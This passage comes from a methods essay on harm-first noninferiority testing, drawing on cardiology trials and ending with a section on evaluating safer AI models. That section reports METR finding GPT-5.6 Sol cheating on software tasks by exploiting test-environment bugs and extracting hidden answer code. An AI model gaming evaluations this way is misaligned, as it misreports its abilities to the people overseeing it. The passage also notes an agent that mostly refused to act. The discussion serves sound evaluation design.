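The HIV example also shows a weakness of requiring a new product to keep a fixed share of the effect. On the logarithmic scale, half of cabotegravir's effect corresponds to preventing 73.2% of infections. A cheaper product that prevented 60% would fail, although it might help many women who cannot get regular injections. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues therefore consider another criterion, inferred efficacy, which requires the new product to prevent at least 30% of infections compared with a hypothetical placebo. Earlier placebo-controlled trials used the same standard.

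If 30 in every 1,000 women would become infected in a year without protection, about 2 would on cabotegravir, 8 on a product that just kept half of cabotegravir's effect, and 21 on a product that just met the 30% standard. The half-effect rule therefore allows nearly four times as many infections as occur on cabotegravir, which is arguably too lenient for women who have access to the injection. For women without access, the rule is too strict.

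The European Medicines Agency accepts retained effect as a statistical safeguard but not as a clinical justification on its own. A large comparator effect does not make a large loss acceptable, so researchers have to explain what the loss would mean for patients.

### Absolute and relative margins

An absolute margin limits the number of extra events, and a relative margin limits the percentage increase. Converting one to the other depends on the comparator's event rate. A margin of 1.6 percentage points is a 20% increase if 8% of patients on the comparator have an event, but a 40% increase if only 4% do.

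The FDA set an absolute margin for reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. It started from trials in which streptokinase had reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a cautious estimate of 2.1. Requiring reteplase to preserve half of the 2.1-point effect gave a margin of 1.05 points, which reteplase met. But mortality without these drugs was falling as other care improved, so the same relative reduction would save fewer lives per thousand patients, and M1 would no longer be 2.1 points. For later drugs, the agency switched to relative margins. The tenecteplase trial had to rule out a risk ratio of 1.14 against alteplase, and did so with an upper limit of 1.104.

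Relative effects tend to be more stable than absolute effects in cardiovascular trials, so a relative margin is safer for showing that a drug works at all. An absolute margin is easier to weigh against a reduction in harm, because patients care more about their chance of having a heart attack than about a ratio. However, an absolute margin becomes more lenient in relative terms if fewer events occur than expected.

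In TWILIGHT, the event rate was lower than assumed, which made the margin larger in relative terms. The trial planned to randomize 8,200 patients to have 80% power to rule out an increase of 1.6 percentage points in the rate of death, heart attack or stroke. By the standard formula, those figures imply an assumed event rate of about 7%. The margin is a 22% relative increase at that rate, but a 41% increase at the observed rate of 3.9%.

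The low event rate also made the test easier to pass. With the standard error the trial achieved, it had about 94% power to rule out a 1.6-point difference if dropping aspirin did no harm, even though the investigators had randomized fewer patients than planned. If they had fixed a relative margin of 1.22, the power would have been only about 37%, and the trial would have narrowly failed, because the upper limit of the hazard ratio's confidence interval was 1.25. That failure would have been due to a shortage of events, since the estimated hazard ratio was 0.99. TWILIGHT is therefore weaker evidence about relative risk than its small p-value suggests.

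Other trials of stopping aspirin also had generous margins. The table converts each margin to the other scale, using the event rate the investigators observed in patients on two drugs.

| Trial | Planned margin | Event rate on both drugs | Margin on the other scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWILIGHT | 1.6 points | 3.9% | 41% increase |
| NEO-MINDSET | 2.5 points | 5.5% | 45% increase |
| ULTIMATE-DAPT | 2.5 points | 3.7% | 68% increase |
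| PREMIUM | Hazard ratio of 1.50 | 8.5% | About 4 points |

Researchers can guard against a low event rate by setting both an absolute and a relative margin in advance and requiring the result to satisfy both. The trial then needs more patients if events turn out to be rare, which is reasonable if the researchers want to draw conclusions about relative risk.

### How TWILIGHT's margin was set

Mehran and Baber justify TWILIGHT's margin by precedent. Following precedent makes trials easier to compare, but it does not show that the first margin was a good one.

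The standard method would not have helped much. It suits a trial in which a new drug replaces an old one, but TWILIGHT tested the removal of a drug. The benefit at risk was whatever aspirin adds to ticagrelor. Patients on ticagrelor alone give up all of that benefit by design, so requiring them to keep half of it makes no sense.

The investigators could instead have required ticagrelor alone to preserve half of the effect of both drugs compared with no antiplatelet treatment. That would require an estimate of how patients with modern stents fare without antiplatelet drugs, and a trial to find out would be unethical. The margin for stopping a drug therefore has to be based mainly on a judgement about how many extra heart attacks, strokes and deaths are acceptable in exchange for less bleeding.

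### How much utility is a reduction in harm worth?

In a harm-first trial, the researchers expect the new option to reduce harm, so they can ask how much utility that reduction is worth. Suppose they judge one death, heart attack or stroke to be as bad as *w* bleeds. If the new option prevents *b* bleeds per thousand patients, the largest acceptable loss is *b*/*w* extra deaths, heart attacks or strokes per thousand, because beyond that the new option does more harm than good.

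The table shows the margins that TWILIGHT's reduction of 31 bleeds per thousand patients, or 20 at the lower end of the interval, would justify for different values of *w*.

| Bleeds judged as bad as one death, heart attack or stroke | Margin if 31 bleeds are prevented | Margin if 20 bleeds are prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 3 | 1.0 point | 0.7 points |
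| 5 | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |

Given the benefit the trial found, a margin of 1.6 points weights one death, heart attack or stroke about the same as two bleeds. But the investigators did not know the benefit when they set the margin. They had planned for a bleeding rate of 4.5% among patients taking both drugs and a reduction of 28%, or about 13 fewer bleeds per thousand patients. The margin allowed up to 16 extra deaths, heart attacks or strokes per thousand, so under the planning assumptions each of these events counted for less than one bleed.

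Probably no one on the trial believed this. The test was also stricter than the margin alone suggests, since with the planned sample size the trial would have failed to show noninferiority if the estimated increase had exceeded about 0.5 points. Still, a reader who knew only that the trial had shown less bleeding and noninferiority could not have concluded that the trade-off was favourable. That conclusion depends on the size of the bleeding reduction and the upper end of the utility interval, both of which were much better in TWILIGHT than the design required.

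### Can an expected benefit justify a wider margin?

Regulators disagree about whether less harm should justify a wider utility margin. The FDA says that a larger margin (M2) may be justified if the new drug is shown to have an important advantage, for example on safety. The European Medicines Agency agrees that a modest loss of efficacy may be acceptable in the final assessment of benefits and risks. But it does not accept an assumed advantage as a reason for a wider margin at the planning stage, because the trial may not confirm that advantage.

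A harm-first gate partly addresses the European objection, because the researchers cannot claim noninferiority until they have shown less harm. But passing the gate does not show that the reduction is as large as they assumed. In a sufficiently large trial, a reduction of one bleed per thousand would be enough to pass, and the same wide utility margin would then apply.

Researchers can deal with this by requiring a minimum reduction in harm. If they consider a death, heart attack or stroke as bad as two bleeds and want a utility margin of 1.0 point, the harm test should rule out any reduction smaller than 2.0 points. TWILIGHT would have passed both tests, but it would have barely passed the harm test because its interval for bleeding ended at a reduction of 2.01 points. This requires a much larger trial unless the expected reduction is well above the minimum. A trial planned around 13 fewer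 bleeds per thousand patients would almost certainly fail a harm test that required 20.

The European Medicines Agency recommends a different approach when each treatment may have its own advantages. Companies should first show that the new drug works better than a placebo would, then show its advantages over the comparator, and leave the weighing of losses against advantages to the overall assessment. This utility-first order avoids fixing that trade-off in advance, but it also lets people wait until they have seen the results to say how much loss they would accept.

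In August 2026, the European Medicines Agency still listed its *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) as a draft. Consultation ran from November 2025 to May 2026. The guideline would replace a 2005 guideline on choosing margins and a 2000 document on switching between superiority and noninferiority. The FDA lists its guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), as final.

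### Asking patients

The value of *w* is a judgement about what matters to patients, so it seems natural to ask them. The European draft recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially when clinical evidence is sparse. Researchers can also run a survey in which they describe a treatment that prevents, say, 30 bleeds per thousand patients, then gradually raise its risk of heart attack until the respondent prefers the old treatment.

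Suppose half of the patients in a survey would accept at least 6 extra heart attacks per thousand in exchange for 30 fewer bleeds. The median patient then considers one heart attack as bad as five bleeds, and the margin would be 0.6 percentage points. If a quarter of the patients would accept no more than 2 extra heart attacks, a treatment that caused 6 would be unacceptable to them, even with 30 fewer bleeds. The median also doesn't show the difference between people who fear another bleed and people who fear another heart attack.

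Survey answers depend on how researchers describe the events, and few respondents will have experienced both. A utility endpoint that combines deaths with mild heart attacks is especially hard to ask patients about, because they would probably accept very different numbers of each. But a doctor who chooses a margin without a survey faces the same difficulties and usually leaves the exchange rate unstated, while a survey produces a number that critics can dispute.

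### Letting the budget decide

Sample size often influences the margin more than any of these arguments. If 4% of patients have an event on either treatment, a trial with 80% power needs about 4,700 patients for a margin of 1.6 percentage points, 12,100 for 1.0 point and 33,500 for 0.6 points. The 0.6-point margin that the invented patients prefer would therefore require about seven times as many patients as TWILIGHT's 1.6-point margin.

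The FDA says that cardiovascular trials typically require a new drug to keep half of the comparator's effect at least partly because requiring 60% or more would make the trials impractically large. The convention therefore partly reflects practical limits on trial size, and researchers should not cite it as evidence that patients would accept losing the other half.

The European Medicines Agency is stricter. If no feasible trial can rule out an important loss, it wants researchers to acknowledge that they cannot show noninferiority to the expected standard. It considers picking an achievable margin and claiming noninferiority anyway to be bad practice. This is the better rule for a harm-first trial, because the claim of less harm still stands if the utility test fails, and readers can use the published utility interval to judge for themselves whether the reduction in harm justifies the possible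 loss of utility.

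## Sizing the study and reporting the result

The noninferiority margin determines how many people the utility test needs, which is often far more than the harm test needs. Researchers who size a study for the harm test alone may show less harm but have too little data to draw a firm conclusion about utility.

### Power when both tests must succeed

In a harm-first study, researchers can claim noninferiority on utility only if both tests succeed. If each test has 80% power and the two are independent, the chance that both succeed is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Even if the treatment really is less harmful and equally useful, more than a third of studies would fail to show both. The FDA suggests about 90% power for each endpoint, which raises the chance that both tests succeed to 81%.

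An invented example shows how the two requirements can differ. Suppose 8% of people suffer the harm on the old treatment and 5% on the new one. Utility fails in 4% of people on either treatment, and the margin is 1.6 percentage points. The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

*n* = (z<sub>alpha</sub> + z<sub>beta</sub>)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the event rates in the two arms. For the harm test, *d* is the expected reduction in harm. For the utility test, it is the distance between the true loss and the margin. With a one-sided alpha of 0.025 and 90% power, the squared term is about 10.51, so:

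- the harm test needs 10.51 × (0.0736 + 0.0475) / 0.03², or about 1,414 people per arm;
- the utility test needs 10.51 × (0.0384 + 0.0384) / 0.016², or about 3,150 people per arm.

The table shows the power at several sizes. The last column assumes that the tests are independent.

| People per arm | Power for harm | Power for utility | Chance that both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,414 | 90% | 58% | 53% |
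| 2,000 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 2,500 | 99% | 82% | 82% |
| 3,150 | 99.8% | 90% | 90% |

With 1,414 people per arm, the combined claim has close to a 50% chance of succeeding. With 3,150, the harm test is almost certain to succeed, so the researchers don't need to add more people to allow for having two tests. They would need to if both tests required about the same number of people, because each test would then need about 95% power to give 90% for the pair, which takes about 23% more people.

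A larger study also makes the harm test easier to pass. If 8% of the comparison group suffers the harm, an observed reduction of about 1.9 percentage points is enough to pass with 1,414 people per arm, and about 1.3 points is enough with 3,150 per arm. This strengthens the case for requiring a minimum reduction in harm.

### The assumption that no utility is lost

The figure of 3,150 assumes that the new treatment loses no utility, which is optimistic when harm and benefit come from the same mechanism. If utility failures rise from 4.0% to 4.5%, the true loss is well within the margin, but the power of the utility test falls from 90% to 58%. Restoring 90% power takes about 7,070 people per arm.

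Researchers rarely know the true loss in advance. *Musings on Multiple Endpoints in RCTs*, a statistician's critique, discusses power calculations under the heading "Power Voodoo" and points out that sizing a study is difficult even with one endpoint. A more honest plan gives the power for several possible losses. If the researchers think a loss of zero and a loss of 0.5 points are equally likely, the average power with 3,150 people per arm is about 74%, which is a better estimate of their chance of success than 90%.

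Researchers should also allow for participants they will have to exclude from an analysis. If they expect to exclude 10%, they need to recruit about 3,500 per arm to keep 3,150.

### What correlation changes

Correlation between the endpoints changes the chance that both tests succeed. When the correlation is positive, a treatment that looks better by chance on one endpoint tends to look better on the other too. If each test has 80% power, the chance that both succeed is 61% with a correlation of −0.5, 64% with no correlation and 69% with a correlation of 0.5. It reaches 80% only with a correlation of 1.

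When events are rare, the correlation is usually too weak to matter much. Suppose 6.5% of people suffer the harm and 4% have a utility failure. Even if people who suffer the harm are three times as likely as average to have a utility failure, the correlation is only about 0.1, and the 64% becomes 65%. The same frail patients tend to have both kinds of event, but this gives researchers little reason to plan a smaller study.

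### Choosing a procedure by what each claim is worth

Power measures success as all or nothing, but a sponsor may value some claims more than others. *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials* (Spiers, Grayling and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the testing procedure with the highest expected gain. The sponsor first assigns a value to every possible set of successful claims. A computer then simulates many trials and searches for the graph (the starting shares of alpha and the arrows between hypotheses) with the highest average value. Every candidate graph controls the familywise error rate, so the chosen graph does too.

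Spiers and colleagues, who work at GSK and Johnson & Johnson, give an osteoporosis example in which the trial has no value unless the drug reduces spinal fractures. Approval on that endpoint is worth $100 million a year, and claims about hip fractures and bone density add $25 million each. They say many sponsors use a fixed sequence because it is simple. The risk of stopping early then encourages sponsors to order endpoints by likelihood of success instead of by value.

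The same calculation applies to the hypothetical study with 1,414 people per arm. Suppose the combined claim is worth 100 points and either claim alone is worth 40. Testing harm first gives a 53% chance of establishing the combined claim and a 37% chance of establishing the harm claim alone, for an expected gain of about 68 points. Testing utility first gives the same chance of establishing the combined claim but only a 6% chance of establishing the utility claim alone, for an expected gain of about 55 points.

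The method makes sponsors state their priorities, which is useful, but those priorities are the sponsors' own. The gain assigned to a claim also cannot be negative, so a sponsor can give zero value to a claim of less bleeding for a drug that causes more heart attacks, but cannot subtract value for the harm to patients who might be misled by that claim.

### Reporting an endpoint that the researchers never tested

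If the harm test fails, the researchers should still publish the utility estimate, its interval and the margin. They should say that the plan did not allow a formal test, and leave out the p-value and the word "noninferior". They might write: "Utility failures differed by 0.1 points (95% interval −0.9 to 1.1; margin 1.6). Because the harm test failed, we did not test noninferiority." Readers can still see that the whole interval lies below the margin.

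NEO-MINDSET, the trial of stopping aspirin soon after stenting, shows the same situation with the endpoints reversed. The utility test failed, so bleeding was not formally tested. The abstract by Guimarães and colleagues gives a p-value for noninferiority but only the difference and interval for bleeding, and its conclusion does not mention bleeding. Giacoppo calls the bleeding reduction significant, but adds that this is without adjustment for multiple tests and that the plan ruled out a formal test of bleeding. Radcliffe Cardiology's news report, *P2Y12 Monotherapy Post-PCI Fails Noninferiority in ACS*, omits these qualifications and calls monotherapy "superior" on bleeding.

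Stopping aspirin probably did reduce bleeding, as the report claims, since the whole interval is well below zero. But "superior" implies that the trial formally established this, so readers would count one success and one failure when the trial had no formal success. The same wording would be much more misleading for an interval that only just excluded zero. It would be better to write that fewer patients bled without aspirin, give the interval, and state that the investigators did not formally test the difference.

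The FDA has a similar position on drug labels. A label can include descriptive analyses without p-values, but it should not imply that an analysis from outside the testing plan supports a statistically rigorous conclusion.

When the harm test succeeds and the utility test fails, the usual mistake is to call the new treatment "inferior". That claim requires a confidence interval entirely on the unfavourable side of no difference.

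### SURPASS-CVOT: a sequence that stopped at superiority

SURPASS-CVOT compared two injected diabetes drugs, tirzepatide and dulaglutide, in 13,299 people with type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease. The median follow-up was four years. The primary endpoint was cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke. The investigators tested noninferiority first, with a margin of 1.05 on the hazard ratio, and then superiority.

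*Cardiovascular Outcomes with Tirzepatide versus Dulaglutide in Type 2 Diabetes* (Nicholls, Pavo, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) reports primary events in 801 patients on tirzepatide (12.2%) and 862 on dulaglutide (13.1%). The hazard ratio was 0.92 (95.3% confidence interval, 0.83 to 1.01). The confidence level was 95.3% rather than 95% because an interim analysis had used some of the alpha. Tirzepatide was noninferior (p = 0.003), but the trial did not show that it was superior (p = 0.09).

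The sequence stopped there. Corrao, Cosentino and Federici (2026), in *SURPASS‐CVOT and the Emerging Biology of Cardiometabolic Benefit*, therefore classify the other results as exploratory, although some look impressive:

| Endpoint | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.94) |
| Primary endpoint plus procedures to reopen or bypass heart arteries | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.96) |
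| Kidney composite | 0.77 (0.68 to 0.88) |

Other reports of the trial differ in how clearly they disclose that these results were not corrected for multiple tests. Eli Lilly's *Lilly's Mounjaro (tirzepatide), a GIP/GLP-1 dual agonist, demonstrated cardiovascular protection* (2025), a press release from the maker of both drugs, put the 16% lower death rate in a subheading and disclosed the lack of correction in the text and footnotes. The American College of Cardiology's *ACCEL Lite* (2026) summarizes the trial as showing "superior kidney protection" and lower mortality, without mentioning the lack of correction.

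The evidence on deaths is still fairly strong, with a two-sided p-value of 0.002. If the investigators had examined ten independent endpoints and tirzepatide had affected none of them, the chance of at least one p-value that small would be about 2%. Nobody can apply a precise correction without knowing how many results might have been emphasized. Later analyses need more caution. *Cardiorenal Outcomes With Tirzepatide Compared With Dulaglutide in Patients With Diabetes* (2026) covers a wider range of outcomes and is labelled post hoc, meaning the researchers chose the analysis after the trial had ended.

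Even the successful test depends on a disputed margin. Dulaglutide's placebo-controlled trial, REWIND, found a hazard ratio of 0.88 (0.79 to 0.99). Preserving half of the effect at the cautious end of that interval, 0.99, gives a margin of about 1.005, which tirzepatide would have failed to meet with its upper limit of 1.01. Corrao and colleagues mention this stricter margin, though they attribute it to REWIND's point estimate. The planners derived the 1.05 margin from placebo-controlled trials of several similar drugs, according to *Transitioning to active-controlled trials to evaluate cardiovascular safety and efficacy*. Pooling those trials gives a more stable estimate but assumes that they are a good guide to dulaglutide's effect.

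In August 2026, the FDA approved tirzepatide for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke in adults with type 2 diabetes at high cardiovascular risk. AJMC's *FDA Expands Tirzepatide Label to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk in Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) reports that the approval was based on SURPASS-CVOT. Tirzepatide failed the trial's test of superiority to dulaglutide, but a drug that keeps much of dulaglutide's benefit is still better than no treatment. That supports a claim of reduced risk, but not a claim that tirzepatide protects the heart better than dulaglutide.

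### The carvedilol dispute

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about what to do when carvedilol failed on the planned endpoint but an unplanned one suggested that it saved lives. Carvedilol is a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. *Carvedilol and the Food and Drug Administration approval process* (Fisher and Moyé, 1999) describes its heart failure programme, which had four trials in the United States and one in Australia and New Zealand.

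Three of the four American trials had exercise tolerance as their primary endpoint, and none found a significant improvement. But in the results published in 1996, 22 of about 700 patients on carvedilol died (3.2%), compared with 31 of about 400 on placebo (7.8%). According to Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?*, this was a 65% reduction in the risk of death, with an interval from 39% to 80% and a p-value below 0.001. Death from any cause was not a primary or secondary endpoint.

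The statistician Lemuel Moyé argued for holding to the plan. In his view, a trial has a limited allowance of false positive risk, and the investigators had assigned all of it to exercise tolerance, leaving none for deaths, however small the p-value. He worried that researchers who abandon a failed endpoint for a more attractive one will regularly give the public false findings.

Lloyd Fisher, also a statistician, disagreed, arguing that a rule about planned endpoints should not outweigh strong evidence about survival. The investigators similarly argued that death matters more than exercise tolerance, that the reduction in deaths was large, and that chance was an unlikely explanation. A p-value of 0.001 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for as many as 50 endpoints at a two-sided alpha of 0.05.

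That calculation is a good reply to the charge that the investigators had found one lucky result among many. It doesn't fully answer Moyé's argument, because nobody had listed the candidate endpoints in advance, so no one can say how many to correct for. But his argument shows only that the trial's error guarantee doesn't cover the finding on deaths, not that the finding was probably false.

The trials of two other heart failure drugs, vesnarinone and amlodipine, support his caution. Each drug greatly reduced deaths in an early trial that did not have total mortality as its primary endpoint, but larger trials did not confirm either result. The carvedilol result was also based on only 53 deaths, and an early estimate from so few events can easily be too large.

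The first panel of FDA advisers, which included many statisticians, voted against carvedilol. On 27 February 1997, a panel with more clinicians voted in favour, and the FDA later approved the drug for heart failure. *More News on Carvedilol* (1997) suggests that the 415-patient trial from Australia and New Zealand and a reanalysis of the American data influenced the second vote. The change of membership may also have mattered. A later trial confirmed that carvedilol reduces deaths in heart failure, and trials of two other beta blockers found the same benefit. The approval turned out well, but that does not prove it was the right decision on the evidence available in 1997, when a later trial might still have shown that carvedilol, like vesnarinone, increased deaths.

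The investigators could have avoided much of the dispute by reserving a small share of alpha for deaths. If they had assigned 0.045 to exercise and 0.005 to deaths, the observed p-value for deaths would have supported a formal claim. But a reserved share can also be too small. In CAPRICORN, a later trial of carvedilol after a heart attack, deaths fell by 23%. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAPRICORN trial* reports that this was not significant because the alpha for deaths had changed to 0.005 partway through the trial. Pink Sheet's *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim* reports that FDA advisers still supported the claim about deaths because of other carvedilol trials and experience with other beta blockers. Using outside evidence this way was sensible, but the label should have mentioned that the result missed its threshold.

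Researchers running a harm-first study could face the same problem if the harm test fails but utility improves greatly. The honest course is to report the improvement prominently as a descriptive result and test it in a new study. If people would die waiting for that study, regulators may reasonably act sooner, but they should say that they are relying on more than the trial's formal result.

### Why dropouts and non-adherence make noninferiority easier

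Trial participants do not always take their assigned treatment. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in their assigned group, whatever they took, while a per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the plan closely. *Statistical controversies in reporting of clinical trials* (Pocock, 2015) includes alternatives to intention-to-treat among the field's disputed topics. The choice between these analyses matters especially in noninferiority trials.

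Suppose utility fails in 4% of people who take the old treatment and 6% of those who take the new one, a loss of 2 percentage points. If a quarter of the new group switches back to the old treatment at the start, that group's failure rate falls to 5.5% and the observed loss to 1.5 points, just under the 1.6-point margin. With 3,150 people per arm and a true loss of exactly 1.6 points, the same switching would raise the chance of falsely claiming noninferiority from 2.5% to about 11%.

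Switching has the opposite effect on the harm test. In the earlier example, it would shrink the reduction in harm from 3.0 points to 2.25 and cut the power from 90% to about 66% with 1,414 people per arm. A harm-first gate therefore gives some protection against a badly run trial, because the trial has to show a difference in harm before the researchers can claim that the difference in utility is small. The protection is weak if the reduction in harm is very large.

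Non-adherence does not always make the groups look alike. In SURPASS-CVOT, 13.3% of patients on tirzepatide and 10.2% of those on dulaglutide stopped treatment because of adverse events. Patients who stop a protective drug without replacing it lose its protection, so the extra withdrawals probably made tirzepatide look slightly worse.

A per-protocol analysis removes the people who switched, but it can introduce a different bias. Suppose each group has 3,000 people, with 120 utility failures on the old treatment (4%) and 180 on the new one (6%). In the new group, 300 people develop warning symptoms and go back to the old treatment, and 60 of them later have a utility failure. Excluding all 300 leaves 120 failures among 2,700 people, or 4.4%. The loss then appears to be only 0.4 points instead of 2, because the analysis has removed the people who did worst on the new treatment.

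Researchers therefore often run both intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses and claim noninferiority only if both succeed. As with co-primary endpoints, each analysis can use the full alpha. If the results disagree, the researchers need to find out who stopped treatment and why. Intention-to-treat estimates the effect of offering the new treatment to people who may abandon it, while per-protocol tries to estimate the effect of actually taking it.

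Neither analysis solves the problem of missing outcomes. If researchers lose track of 20% of people in both groups and count them as successes, a loss of 2.0 points shrinks to 1.6. Even a little missing data can matter when the margin is narrow. With 3,150 people per arm, 2% is 63 people, and counting all of them as failures in the new group alone would add 2.0 points to the loss, which is more than the margin. That worst case is unlikely, but researchers can report how many missing people would have to be failures before the noninferiority test failed.

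### Checks for an auditor

An auditor who wants to know whether a harm-first result deserves its formal claim can work through these checks:

1. Read the trial's registry history, not just the current entry. Compare the endpoints in the earliest version with those in the published paper. In a trial called ISCHEMIA, for example, the original primary endpoint became a secondary one.
2. Find the earliest dated document that states the testing order and the rule for stopping. A registry may list two primary endpoints without saying which must succeed first, so the auditor may need the protocol or the statistical analysis plan. The date should be earlier than anyone's access to results by treatment group.
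3. Look for changes to the margin or to alpha, and ask who knew what when they made them. A change can be legitimate if the people who made it had not seen the results by group. Secondary accounts are not reliable enough for this check. For CAPRICORN, 2 Minute Medicine gives the threshold for deaths as 0.005 and Pink Sheet gives it as 0.004.
4. Recalculate the sample size from the stated assumptions. If the study had enough people only for the harm test, a failed utility test says little about the treatment.
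5. Compare the intention-to-treat and per-protocol results for utility, and count the missing outcomes in each group.
6. Check that the paper gives an estimate and interval for every planned endpoint, including those the researchers never reached. Then read the abstract, the press release and any product label for words such as "superior" or "noninferior" attached to an untested result.

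## Setting up a harm-first evaluation of an AI system

Developers can use the same design to decide whether a safer version of an AI model should replace the current one. They first test whether the new version complies with fewer harmful requests, then whether it completes benign tasks about as well. As with drugs that prevent clots, harm and utility are linked, because a model trained to refuse more often may also refuse requests that only look harmful.

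The steps are to define the two endpoints, give both models the same prompts, fix the margin and the order, freeze the plan, and test. An invented example with 1,000 harmful requests and 1,500 benign tasks shows how the tests work.

### Defining the endpoints

The harm endpoint is the percentage of harmful requests that the model complies with. Researchers have to decide in advance whether a partial answer counts as compliance, because a team that decides after seeing the results can pick the definition that gives the result it prefers. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that divide their work among many small subnetworks, called experts. Running fewer experts makes these models faster, but it can also make them comply with more harmful requests. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the increase was 18.4 percentage points when an automated judge scored the answers.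 When human reviewers scored them, it was 17.0 points if partial compliance counted and 13.6 if only clearly harmful answers did. Each of these figures is defensible.

The utility endpoint is the percentage of benign tasks that the model completes. A refusal has to count as a failure, because otherwise a model could become safer by doing nothing. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for AI agents to pass a user's requirements to one another. In one condition, where the requirements were altered on the way, the most secure method never carried out a decision that broke a requirement, so it would have had a perfect score on the harm endpoint. But it stopped without acting in 97.9% of runs and completed no tasks correctly.

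Researchers also need a rule for cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, and it detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how these attempts are scored:

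| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. Discarding them also has the same weakness as a per-protocol analysis, which excludes participants because of what happened during the trial.

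In a harm-first evaluation, how researchers score cheating could change whether a model passes the utility test. Suppose the current model and a safer version both solve 74% of tasks honestly, but the current model passes another 4% by cheating and the safer version only another 1%. If cheating counts as success, the safer version appears to lose 3 points of utility just because it cheats less. Counting cheating as failure is better for most purposes, provided the researchers look equally hard for it in both models.

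Finally, the utility endpoint should measure the work itself, not a convenient proxy. *Operon-S1* (Hou, Yang et al., 2026) cites a system that makes decisions for an AI agent browsing the web. Training raised the system's agreement with reference decisions from 19% to 75%, with no corresponding gain in completed tasks.

### Giving both models the same prompts

AI researchers can give every prompt to both models and compare the two answers, whereas each patient in a drug trial usually receives only one of the treatments. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others. Only the prompts where the two models' outcomes differ help show which model is better.

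Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the current model completes, *c* the number that only the safer version completes, and *n* the total. The difference in success is (*c* − *b*)/*n*, and its standard error is approximately

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Researchers can use the exact McNemar test to check whether two models differ. If the models are equally good, each changed outcome is equally likely to favor either one. The noninferiority test instead needs a confidence interval for the difference. Potraghloo and colleagues use both tests and calculate the interval with Tango's method, which is more reliable than the simple formula when few outcomes change.

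Some outcomes change between runs of the same model. When Potraghloo and colleagues reran the unmodified Qwen1.5-MoE on the same 472 requests in a different order, 9 answers changed from safe to harmful and 11 from harmful to safe. They had set their models to always choose the most probable next word, which should make the answers repeatable, but the hardware does not reproduce batched calculations exactly. Across 84 reruns of seven models, the largest net change was 2.75 points.

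That is uncomfortably close to the study's margin of 3 points, although it is the largest of 84 and most were presumably smaller. Researchers should therefore rerun the current model before choosing a margin. If their models generate words with some randomness, as most deployed models do, they can run each prompt several times and average the results. The analysis should treat all runs of the same prompt as a group, because they represent only one prompt.

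### Fixing the margin and the order

In the invented example, the developers choose a utility margin of 3 percentage points, so they accept up to 30 extra failures per thousand benign tasks in exchange for fewer harmful answers.

That exchange is harder to judge than in a drug trial, where both endpoints come from the same patients. An AI evaluation measures them on two separate sets of prompts and does not show how common each kind is in real use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real requests is harmful. In a million requests, a 4-point drop in harmful compliance prevents 40 harmful answers, while a 3-point loss of utility causes about 30,000 failures on benign tasks. The margin therefore allows about 750 failures for each harmful answer prevented. That might be sensible if the harmful answers could help someone build a weapon, but it is hard to justify if they are only rude. Developers should do this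 calculation with their own traffic before choosing a margin.

Published AI studies justify their margins in several other ways. In *CoVeR*, Roh and Han (2026) tested a search agent that skips most of the checks on whether it has found enough evidence. They set a 2-point margin on the percentage of exactly correct answers before the full run, and describe it as close to the smallest difference the study could detect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, similarly calls its 2-point margin the smallest that a paired comparison could show. It sensibly adds that people for whom a wrong action has serious consequences should use a smaller one.

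A study's resolution is a reason not to choose a smaller margin, but it doesn't show that users would accept the loss. In *CoVeR*, the agent with the full search budget answered 8.0% of questions correctly on the hardest benchmark, so a 2-point loss would have been a quarter of its correct answers. But the observed loss was at most 0.2 points on any benchmark, and the noninferiority test would have succeeded on all three with a margin of 1.5 points.

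*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) defends its 2-point margin by comparing it with the margins in three clinical trials, which were 3.5, 8 and 12 points. This shows that the margin is numerically strict, but the loss that doctors accept in treating blood clots or HIV has no bearing on what users of an AI detector should accept.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of AI image generators, has the closest parallel to the FDA's M2. It sets its margin at half the improvement that an established checking method achieves, or at twice the standard error of the baseline score if that is larger. The first option preserves half of a known benefit. The second is a bad idea because it gives smaller or noisier studies a more lenient margin, but it made no difference in this study. On one model and benchmark, for example, half the improvement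 was 5.55 points and twice the standard error was 2.70.

The order of the tests is simpler to choose. The developers in the example would not replace the current model unless the new version was less harmful, so they test harm first. They also decide to release the new version only if both tests succeed. If the utility test fails, a formal claim of less harm may still be worth publishing.

### Freezing the plan

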